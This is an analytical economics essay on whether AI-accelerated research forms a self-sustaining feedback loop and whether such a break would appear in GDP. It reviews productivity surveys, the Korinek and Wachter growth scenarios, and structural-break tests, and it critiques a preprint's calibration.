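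The need for good judgement might also be less of a barrier than it seems. If experiments became cheap enough, agents could try many directions and keep whatever worked. This would require more chips, so it would avoid the bottleneck only where experiments are small.

### Surveys, code and discoveries

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. The Decoder reports a median gain of 4x for Mythos Preview among 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026. By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported an average gain of about 12x in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

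The latest doubling should not be taken literally, but if it were, it would put Anthropic above the threshold as long as the two models were less than 4.5 ECI points apart. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort, and because one person's productivity differs from the speed of a whole company. Earlier, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people are poor at answering such questions. The survey covered 16 people, according to METR's full review.

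Speeding up one kind of research work speeds up overall progress by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering 1.6-fold but total AI progress by only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. The total gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The same reasoning can be applied in reverse to METR's assessment. If AI has multiplied the overall pace by 1.7 and algorithms account for 70% of progress, the pace of algorithmic progress has about doubled. That takes twice the research effort if λ is 1 and four times if λ is 0.5, both far below twelvefold.

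Counts of code are no better a guide to productivity. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the figure still implies a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers, according to a summary in METR's research notes. The gain depends on how well code substitutes for everything else researchers do. If coding is a third of their work by value, eight times as much code doubles their output at an elasticity of substitution of one, but adds only 19% at an elasticity of 0.3.

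Experiments don't rely on self-reports, but they can have selection problems, as METR (2026) found in its trials with software developers. METR hopes to reduce these problems with shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps higher pay. The problems matter because the best-known trial, which used AI tools from early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Neither that trial nor the later surveys measure how today's best models affect AI researchers' work.

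Discoveries are more direct evidence because they are an output of research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects public records from several fields. People and AI systems are finding software security flaws much faster than before, and mathematical results somewhat faster. The rate at which they find better optimisations, the category closest to algorithmic research, has not changed dramatically.

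This is the strongest public evidence against a powerful loop, because optimisations are easy to check and AI should do well at them. But the note dates from August 2026, before Anthropic finished training Model 3 and Model 4, and it counts only public discoveries. Laboratories have good reason to keep better training methods secret, and METR's later work inside Anthropic suggests that a good deal may have been happening privately.

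### Figures the laboratories already hold

Researchers most need a direct measurement of u. Laboratories could randomly assign researchers to an older or a newer model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. METR described such a pilot on 30 November 2026. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for adjusting a language model. If the models are ten ECI points apart, a return of 9% per point implies 2.4 times as much research effort from the same people, and the 15% threshold implies almost five times as much. A modest trial could detect a difference that large. One well-defined task would not cover the choice of research direction, so laboratories would need to repeat the trial with more open-ended work.

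Spending on AI agents as a share of all research spending would provide a second estimate. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting point, so the share could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would imply feedback loops of very different strengths. Fast growth in agent work also raises research effort. If algorithms did not improve faster to match, the return to research would be falling, and the threshold would be higher than 15%.

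Estimating the returns to research also requires newer data. Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on knowing how much compute went into each model, and public figures since 2024 are poor. The ideal experiment for testing the compute bottleneck would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but it would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If doubling either one alone achieved little but doubling both achieved a lot, compute would limit a software-only loop.

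Anthropic already has many of these figures. METR saw the company's records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on agents. Anthropic could publish them as index numbers, with 2024 set to 100, and leave out the methods behind them, since McCandlish's concern about giving competitors a roadmap applies mainly to the methods. With three or four such series, outside economists could recalculate the loop's strength every few months and see whether it was approaching one.

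## Does a break in AI reach GDP?

### The computing precedent

Faster progress at an AI laboratory raises output only if the rest of the economy puts it to use, and the history of computing suggests that this can take decades. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found that the cost of computation began to fall far faster around the middle of the twentieth century. GDP shows no matching break. US income per person grew more slowly from 1973 to 1995, when computers were spreading through offices and factories, than in the two decades before, when few firms owned one.

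Output did eventually respond, but only briefly. US output per hour rose by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the boom faded, according to Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*. By Charles Jones's figures, annual TFP growth was 1.4 percentage points higher in 1995–2007 than in 1973–1990. Even if computers caused all of that difference, they raised TFP by about 18% over the twelve years. A slope break in the price of computing in the 1940s led to something like a level shift in output half a century later.

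### How a fast-improving sector loses weight

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the constant-growth model) has explained why this is normal, using an example from farming quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But corn became cheap as farming improved, and agriculture shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent.

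A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its own productivity growth. If its price falls and people don't buy proportionally more, the share falls too. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu build a growth model on this point. In their model, technology makes machines better at the tasks they already do, which shrinks their share of spending, and lets them take over new tasks, which increases it. If the two effects balance, the economy grows at a constant rate however fast the machines improve.

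For example, suppose a sector accounts for 4% of spending, its price halves every two years, and the elasticity of substitution between it and everything else is 0.5.

| Years | Share of spending, no new uses | Yearly contribution to growth, no new uses | Yearly contribution if new uses keep the share at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.25 points | 1.4 points |
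| 20 | 0.1% | 0.05 points | 1.4 points |

Without new uses, the sector can never add more than 8.5% to output in total, even if its product becomes free.

Computers' share of US business income has stayed between about 3% and 4.3% since the 1990s, so firms must have kept finding new uses for them. With a 3% share and computing power growing 37% a year, computing would have contributed about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. This is an upper estimate, because much of the extra power does little for users. Computing may therefore be one of the inventions that Charles Jones suggests kept growth from slowing. For AI to do more than this, its share of the economy has to rise while its price falls.

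### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work out how much AI could add to US GDP by 2030. The Jones here is Charles. Their model divides the economy into tasks, and each task into instances, such as the review of one contract. AI enters through three main numbers:

- m is the share of the economy's work, weighted by pay, that AI is able to affect.
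- d is the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- a is the gain in productivity each time they use it, on a logarithmic scale.

Multiplying m by d gives the share of all work that AI performs. To a first approximation,

gain in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × m × d × a

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Two further inputs are the fraction of AI use that replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI takes over.

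| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Result:** TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
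| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income, now 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, now 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because automation makes capital more valuable and investors supply more of it. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than without AI, which adds more to GDP than the TFP gain does. The GDP gain depends on how readily investors supply capital. It would be only 21% if capital were much harder to expand, and 43% if the world supplied unlimited capital at the present return. The model also omits the fact that people who expect to be much richer tend to save less. Korinek and colleagues say that including this could raise the return to capital substantially, which would probably mean less investment and slower growth.

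The idea production function in the model has β close to 3, but research contributes little. AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so it adds to research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, of which only 0.6% arrives by 2030. Better ideas also do not make AI more capable in the model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably driven by self-improving AI systems, but the model takes their improvement as given through m and a, so it cannot be used to test whether the feedback inside AI laboratories is strong enough to drive that scenario. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the innovation effect a likely lower bound for this reason.

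The Anthropic Institute published the study, and Korinek heads Anthropic's economic research on transformative AI. Anthropic sells the product whose effects the study describes, and the starting value of m comes from records of how people use Claude at work. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, but the most dramatic one gets the most attention. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited that scenario's $44 trillion US economy at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in October, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. The equations are public, though, so anyone can check which assumption produces that figure.

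### The share of work that AI does

The table below starts from the substantial scenario and switches one group of inputs at a time to its extreme value. It uses the model's exact equations but leaves out unemployment, so the first and last results are higher than the published ones.

| Change to the substantial scenario | GDP above the path without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Each use of AI raises productivity by 123%, not 57% | 11% |
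| AI replaces workers in 90% of uses and creates no new tasks | 12% |
| AI performs 30% of all work, not 12% | 25% |
| All of these | 43% |

The share of work that AI performs matters far more than any other term because it multiplies all the others. This is also true of older forecasts. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs of Daron Acemoglu with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in 2024. Acemoglu calculated a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel calculated 6.8%. Acemoglu put the share of work that AI would profitably do at 4.6%, and Aghion and Bunel put it at 30%. This 6.5-fold gap explains most of the tenfold difference in their results.

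In mid-2026, m was about 14% and d about 10%, so AI performed roughly 1.4% of all work. To reach the extreme scenario, that share would have to be 21 times as large by January 2030, doubling every nine or ten months. In the substantial scenario, it would have to double about every 13 months. The share depends on whether people use AI for a task as well as whether AI can do it. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek points out that even an amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

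The 15% growth rate is also temporary in this model, because AI can affect at most the 62% of work that is cognitive. If AI did all of that work and the gain per task stayed at its 2030 value, GDP would level off at about 2.3 times the path without AI. Even unlimited productivity in cognitive work would lift GDP less than sixfold, because people would still do everything else. All three scenarios are therefore level shifts of different sizes, apart from the small effect on ideas. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare inventions of this kind to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated.

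The GDP gain in the extreme scenario is still far larger than in some of Charles Jones's other work. Conversable Economist reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP rises by 19% over a few decades. In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of today's cognitive work and GDP is 32% higher within four years. Part of the gap probably arises because the newer model lets displaced workers move to other occupations and lets capital expand.

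### Four years or fifteen

Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept the break in AI but doubt that GDP will follow quickly. They call themselves extremely bullish on the technology and think the explosion in capabilities is already happening, though they expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman on monetary policy. They regard growth of 4% to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, which they say would already be massive. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They are arguing against forecasts from inside the AI industry, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 10% to 15% a year and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30%. They also note that Anthropic's own model produces double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

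Their baseline is closer to that scenario than it looks from the growth rates. After 15 years at 4% to 5%, the economy would be between a third and a half larger than after 15 years at 2%. In the extreme scenario, the gain is a third by 2030. Much of the dispute is about how long adoption takes. If both sides expected AI to add 40% to output, that gain would add 8.4 percentage points to annual growth if spread over four years, but 2.2 points if spread over fifteen.

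Those who expect faster growth reply that it does not need anything close to full automation. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of them. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* says the team was surprised by how early and how reliably such growth appears in the model. Korinek and colleagues use a quite different model and get a roughly similar result, with 15% growth when AI performs 30% of the work. Neither model establishes when that much automation will happen.

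In *The Great Inflection?*, an Asterisk debate on explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu also points out that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. This is good evidence that factories, roads and workforces can expand at double-digit rates, but weaker evidence that the United States could grow that fast, because catching-up countries could copy technology that already existed elsewhere. For the leading economies to grow at similar rates, AI would have to supply them with a comparable stock of ready-to-use methods.

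Coey objects that the weak-links model of Jones and Tonetti contains nothing specific to AI, and Bayesian Investor raises a similar objection. Both give fair reason to doubt that lags measured on earlier machines apply to AI, but neither objection includes an estimate of the lags for AI. The adoption figures so far are mixed. Late in 2025, 18% of US firms used AI (32% weighted by employment), and most of those firms used it for only some tasks.

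### What the investment boom implies

Another approach is to infer technology companies' expectations from their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and their forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP. Telecommunications investment in the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that the last dollar of this spending just breaks even, which requires productivity in the AI sector to jump by a factor of about 2.7.

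They treat such jumps as random. After the first, each of two years has a 50% chance of another jump of the same size. There is therefore a 25% chance of no further jumps, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. With two further jumps, AI-sector productivity would have risen about 20-fold in total. After 2030, the yearly chance of a jump drops to about 4%, a figure they infer from stock market valuations.

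If there is no further boom, GDP grows by 5 percentage points more by 2030 than it otherwise would. The top case, labeled "singularity" in the paper, adds 58 points according to the abstract but about 40 according to the introduction. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk.

| Extra GDP by 2030 | Lowest case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | 1.6% | 32.4% |
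| Wachter and Wachter | 5 points | 40 to 58 points |

The lowest case is three times the figure in the Anthropic study because it starts from what investors spend instead of what AI now does at work. It is therefore only as good as the investors' judgement. In the telecommunications boom, companies laid large amounts of optical fibre that sat unused for years. If investors are wrong about AI, the result could be the largest misallocation of capital in history, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026). A company may also invest mainly to keep customers from going to a rival, which can be profitable without adding much to total output.

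The paper also has AI's share of the economy reaching 8% to 39% by 2030. When corn and computing power became cheap, their shares fell or stayed small. The high cases require AI to differ from both, with users spending a larger part of their income on it as it improves.

### The data so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reviewed the US evidence, mostly in June 2026. They find that AI is clearly visible in investment, where spending on data centres and their equipment has climbed sharply. Adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

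AI has also raised prices. Data centres need more memory chips and other components than manufacturers can supply, and software has become more expensive, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. Carollo and colleagues judge these effects large enough to have raised headline inflation. So the price of a given AI capability can fall steeply while the AI boom makes other goods more expensive.

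Productivity growth in the United States has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes other than AI, mainly because the pickup largely began before generative AI had spread. AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far, though they think large and lasting effects are likely later. If AI performs 1.4% of all work and makes that work about 40% more productive, the formula of Korinek and colleagues also gives a small effect, a TFP gain of 0.3% in total, which ordinary fluctuations would easily hide.

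Official figures from around the time of this study show no surge. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025, Delo reports. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder rose only 0.2% over the year. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1% forecasters had expected, according to figures released after most of the Federal Reserve work was complete. One weak quarter is little evidence about AI's effect, but it doesn't support claims that the boom has already arrived.

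Data on individual industries are somewhat more encouraging. In a Financial Times column, *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, Keynes describes work by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. They asked workers how much time AI saved them, and compared each industry's productivity growth since the launch of ChatGPT with its own trend from 2015 to 2019. Productivity growth had increased more in industries where workers reported saving more time. This comparison removes steady differences between industries, but innovative firms might have sped up without AI, and workers may spend the saved time on things that add nothing to output.

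### What GDP misses

GDP includes the building of a data centre as investment straight away, whether or not the centre proves useful. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US real GDP over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. That contribution from construction and equipment, about 0.4 percentage points, would disappear if investment levelled off.

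GDP also misses other contributions from AI. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that companies often record the costs of training models, refining data and creating applications as current expenses, not as investment. Suppose a company pays its staff $1 billion to train a model that will earn money over the next three years. If statisticians treat the model as an asset, GDP rises by $1 billion this year. If they treat the wages as a running cost, the company's value added does not rise until it makes sales. The article concludes that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider effects, as they did in the early years of the information technology boom.

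Quality improvements are the harder problem. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing revenue by a price index, so if the index doesn't account for better models, real output is understated. If households and other final buyers spent 1% of GDP on AI, using Zhu's 7% yearly price fall for individual models instead of the quality-adjusted 40% would understate annual GDP growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

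When a business buys the AI, much of the error cancels out. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI service and bills its clients $500. If the service becomes twice as good and the price index doesn't reflect this, official data understate both the AI company's real output and the law firm's real input by $100. This overstates the law firm's value added by the same amount, so GDP is still correct as long as statisticians measure the legal work properly. However, AI companies look less productive than they are, and their customers look more productive.

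GDP excludes work that people do for themselves. A household that stops paying an accountant $200 and gets the same advice from a chatbot for $20 is better off, but measured GDP falls unless the accountant finds other work and the household spends what it saved. Korinek and colleagues leave such uses of AI out of their model for this reason.

Errors of this kind could hide an AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point a year, about what the modest scenario predicts, but they could not plausibly hide the 15% growth in the extreme scenario. For measured growth to stay at 2% in that case, statisticians would have to miss new output worth 13% of GDP every year.

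### Signs that AI has reached output

Growth in AI use is a poor indicator of GDP growth. ARK Invest, an investment firm, argued in 2026 that US growth could reach double digits because the use of AI tokens had risen 25-fold in a year. Huxiu's *木头姐预言AI推理Token用量增长25倍或使美国GDP达两位数增长* (2026) objects that GDP measures value added, not activity. Mobile data traffic also grew exponentially without a matching rise in GDP. Huxiu reports that ARK assumes productivity growth of 5% to 7% and labour force growth of about 1%, which together give real growth of 6% to 8%, short of double digits.

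The share of work that AI performs is a better early sign. The growth curves in the Anthropic study imply the following path:

| Share of all work AI performs | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The scenarios will be hard to tell apart in 2027 because measurements of this share are rough, but by mid-2028 AI would be doing more than four times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Existing surveys mostly measure whether a firm uses AI at all. Statistical agencies would need to ask how much of each kind of work AI does.

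Spending on AI would show whether it is following the pattern of corn and computers. If AI revenue grew as a share of GDP for several years while the quality-adjusted price kept falling, users would be finding new uses for AI faster than existing uses became cheaper. The measure should count only revenue from customers outside the AI industry, since laboratories and cloud companies buying from one another can inflate the total. A falling share would suggest that AI, though improving quickly, matters less and less for growth.

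The most direct evidence would be productivity growth that stays high, after adjusting for how hard people and machines are working, in industries that use AI but do not build it. Growth in output per hour reached 3% a year in the computer boom, so a few years at that pace would only match the precedent. In the substantial scenario, annual GDP growth would reach 5.4% by 2030, compared with 4.7% in the best year of the dot-com boom. Labour's share of income would also fall by four points in four years, nearly as much as it fell over the four decades after 1980. An investment boom alone could raise GDP for a while without that shift in incomes, so faster growth and a falling labour share together would be much stronger evidence than either one.

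## Where a joint fit of growth history and AI trends fails

A joint fit is a single growth model that matches both the long record of economic output and the short record of AI capabilities and costs. Such a model is easy to write down using the idea production function, but the two records constrain it so loosely that it can match both while its forecast still depends mostly on the modelers' assumptions.

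### Building the model

A researcher would first estimate the growth equation on long-run data, using US productivity growth and the growth of research effort to get the ratio λ/β. The researcher would then split research input into people and machines, with a machine term that is close to zero before some break date and grows quickly afterwards. Estimating the size of that term requires a rule that converts AI data, such as computing power or benchmark scores, into an equivalent number of human researchers. Finally, the researcher would choose a path for AI investment and run the equation forward.

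*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* (2026), a preprint on the server Research Square that has not passed peer review, follows roughly these steps. In the notation used here, its equation is

dA/dt = δ (L + ηM)^λ A^(1−β), with η = η₀ C^b × min(1, M/M*)

L is the number of human researchers, M is the stock of AI capital, and η is the number of researchers that one unit of AI capital replaces. η rises with cumulative computing power C, at a pace set by the exponent b. AI reaches full efficiency only when M reaches a critical mass, M*.

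| Source | Parameter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| US history and the growth literature | λ and β | 0.5 each |
| US history and the growth literature | Capital's share of income | 33% |
| AI data | b, from 131 models released in 2020–2025 | 0.064 |
| AI data | b, from 56 leading models released in 2024–2025 | 0.159 |
| Assumption | AI's share of research effort today | 41% |
| Assumption | TFP growth today | 4.6% a year |
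| Assumption | Time until AI reaches critical mass | about 46 years |

In the baseline projection, TFP growth falls from 4.6% a year at the start to 4.2% in 2050, although the preprint presents this as a marked acceleration from a trend near 1%. In 2050, AI does 77% of research and GDP is 120% higher than without AI. The preprint's historical comparison puts TFP growth in 2024 at 1.1% and AI's effective research labour at 2%, far below the starting values in the table. The calibration sets M* to produce the 46-year date, so the date is an input, although one passage describes it as a result of the model.

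An unedited proof about wages still contains the line "Wait, this suggests the premium falls, which contradicts Part 3!" Peer review would probably catch such slips, but it would not remove the problems below, which affect any joint fit.

### Too few years after the break

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a break at a known date. The researcher fits one equation to all years and separate equations to the years before and after the date, then checks whether the separate equations reduce the squared errors by more than chance would. The researcher has to choose the date without looking at the data, because someone who picks 2024 after seeing a chart bend there will too often find a break where there is none.

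In 1993, Donald Andrews showed how to test for a break when its date is unknown. His method runs the test at every possible date, takes the largest result and compares it with a higher critical value, because searching many dates makes a large result more likely by chance. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Some series have no fixed trend to break, because every shock permanently shifts their level, and they can be hard to tell apart from series with a broken trend. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews tests that distinguish the two.

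These searches need enough data on both sides of a break, so researchers usually exclude the first and last 15% of the sample. With annual data from 1950 to 2026, they can't test for a break after about 2015. A break in 2024 would become testable in 2037, or in 2051 if the series began in 1870, so adding more history delays the test. Excluding less of the sample causes more false alarms. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) reports simulations in which a test that excluded only 5% at each end raised a false alarm 2.3% of the time, when it should have done so 1% of the time.

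In 2003, Andrews proposed a different test for recent breaks, which compares the latest forecast errors with those in earlier stretches of the same length. Van Norden simulated its performance on Canadian productivity, which had grown by 1.4% a year. The test took about six quarters to have a 50% chance of detecting a doubling of trend growth, and about five years for an increase of one half. It can also register an increase in volatility as a change in growth, which matters if an AI investment boom makes output less steady.

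Simple arithmetic gives a sense of the delay for annual GDP growth. Suppose growth varies by 2 percentage points (one standard deviation) around a known average, and years are independent. The average of n years then has a standard error of 2/√n. A lasting rise of d points equals two standard errors when

n = (4/d)²

| Lasting rise in annual growth | Years to reach two standard errors | The same, if successive years have a correlation of 0.3 | Years for an 80% chance of detection, independent years |
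|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 29 | 32 |
| 2 points | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 points | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Persistence lengthens the wait because good years tend to follow good years, so each new observation adds less information. Even without persistence, if the true rise equals two standard errors, the estimated rise will exceed that threshold only about half the time. Uncertainty about the old average lengthens the delay further. Detection was faster for Canadian productivity growth because it had become much steadier than the growth assumed here.

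Statisticians also revise the data. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, but according to research that van Norden cites, estimates of its long-run rate changed little until 1999 and then jumped in 2000. In Canada, strong evidence of a break in 1999 disappeared when Statistics Canada revised GDP in May 2002.

Looking at several series together should help, since a true change in trend ought to appear in wages and consumption as well as output. James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model this way and found that it would have detected the US acceleration within about six quarters. Yet in September 2006 their model gave a probability of under 10% that the United States had been in its low-growth state in the first quarter of that year. By December 2008 the probability for that same quarter was over 95%, and 15 months later it was under 60%. Publishing a regularly updated probability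 is better than declaring whether a break has occurred, but the estimate still lacks data from later years and can be revised.

### From test scores to research effort

A researcher who knew the exact date of the AI break would still need its size in units of research effort. Published rules for this conversion differ widely. In the preprint, which mostly uses a b of 0.08, ten times the computing power makes each unit of AI capital 20% more productive in research. The figures Cunningham and colleagues collected imply that ten times the training compute adds 15 points to the ECI and that each point is worth 15% to 30% more agents. The same increase in compute would therefore be worth roughly 9 to 90 times as many agents.

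The preprint gets its low value by regressing benchmark scores on training compute and using the resulting exponent as a measure of research productivity. This assumes that a model with double the benchmark score is twice as good at research. But the leading models in its sample average 67%, and the maximum score is 100%, so their average cannot double.

Even with a better unit, we would not know the shape of the function. Suppose machines become about 20% more productive with each ECI point, continuously compounded, and total research effort rises fourfold over 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported for their own productivity. Two simple functions fit both numbers. In one, machines work alongside people, and total output is the sum of what each produces. In the other, every project needs a fixed mix of tasks, machines speed up 78% of the work, and people do the remaining 22% at their old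 pace.

| ECI points gained | Research effort, machines add to people | Research effort, machines speed up part of each project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 78 | 4.6 |

After 16 points, one more raises effort by about 16% under the additive function but by less than 3% under the fixed mix of tasks. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 15%. With staff and chips held constant, progress would therefore keep accelerating under the additive function but fade under the fixed mix of tasks as effort approached its ceiling of 4.6. Measuring effort only at the start and after 16 points would not show which of these outcomes to expect.

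Cunningham and colleagues think the shape of the true function isn't obvious, because researchers don't understand the returns to intelligence or the differences between people and AI systems well enough. They point out that the threshold depends only on the function's slope at the current level of capability. Randomised trials with older and newer models could measure that slope. Including a model from the middle of the range would distinguish between the two functions in the table, which predict 1.5 and 2.7 times the original effort there. But the trials would provide no direct evidence about systems more capable than those tested, and long-run growth depends on those systems.

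### When machines do the research

The values of λ and β come from a period when people did almost all the research. A joint fit usually assumes that machine effort follows the same equation. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicit by combining people, experiments and AI agents into a single quantity of research effort. They can then use the human record to predict what machines will do, because every input in their model interacts with existing technology in the same way.

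Economists call a relationship super-exogenous if its parameters stay the same when the process that generates its inputs changes. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, notes that constant parameters within the sample are necessary for this. They are not sufficient, because even if λ and β had stayed constant for 150 years of human research, they could change when machines took over. Copies of an AI system might duplicate each other's work more than people do, or divide it better.

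Small changes would matter a great deal. In the proofs of the preprint, growth becomes explosive when AI's share of research effort exceeds

β / (λ(1 + b))

The table keeps λ at 0.5 and b at 0.08 and changes only β.

| Value of β | AI share at which growth explodes |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% |
| 0.48 | 89% |
| 0.50 | 93% |
| 0.55 | 102%, so never |
| 1.50, which gives the historical ratio λ/β of one third | 278%, so never |

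The first three values of β all appear in the preprint. One proof uses 0.10, described there as standard in the literature. With the assumed AI share of 41%, that value would mean growth is already explosive. Raising β from 0.50 to 0.55 would rule out an explosion.

The preprint's main parameter values also conflict with the history they should reproduce. The preprint cites a roughly tenfold rise in research effort since 1950, or about 3% a year. With λ equal to β, that would produce long-run TFP growth of about 3%, not the 1% it reports for the period before AI. The model produces 1% because its number of human researchers grows only as fast as population, at 1% a year.

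The preprint's treatment of bottlenecks has a similar flaw. It concludes that the threshold rises when people and AI are imperfect substitutes in research, but with an elasticity of substitution of 2, its formula lowers the threshold from 93% to 86%.

Experiments on machine research would be more informative than further study of the human record. A laboratory could estimate λ by giving the same problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and measuring how much faster the larger groups progress. It could then estimate β by repeating the test from more advanced starting points. A real-world jump in research input would also help if someone could measure it, because the immediate response depends on λ alone. The experiments would cover only the problems and models the laboratory chose, and the next generation of models might have different parameters.

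### Inputs that grew together

Computing power and research spending have grown while algorithms have improved. When inputs move together, data on the result cannot show how much each contributed. For example, suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, and a capability score rises by 14 points. The three explanations below fit this history perfectly but give different forecasts if growth in compute slows to about 2.1-fold a year, half its previous rate on a logarithmic scale.

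| Explanation | Points a year so far | Points a year after compute slows |
|---|---|---|
| Only compute matters | 14 | 7 |
| A proportional gain in either input adds the same number of points | 14 | 10 |
| Only algorithms matter | 14 | 14 |

Real inputs do not grow exactly in step, but the differences may be too small to help much in separating their effects. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, a regression needs about 50 times as many observations to estimate each effect as precisely as it could if they were uncorrelated. More AI models from the same few years would help only if some combined a large training run with old methods, or a small run with new ones.

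The regression in the preprint has this problem. Its estimate of b is 2.5 times as large for leading models as for the full sample. The preprint attributes the gap partly to better model designs, training methods and data, so the regression counts gains from algorithms as effects of compute. The preprint also claims that a statistically significant coefficient is strong evidence of a causal effect, but the coefficient could be significant because of improvements that arrived at the same time as the added compute.

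Measuring algorithmic progress separately is hard because researchers usually infer it from the gain in capability that compute does not explain. If they overestimate compute, they underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa. Cunningham and colleagues ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Training some models with old methods and others with new ones at each scale would directly separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. At the largest scale, this would mean paying for another training run of that size with outdated methods, so most tests would use small models, where algorithmic gains may be smaller.

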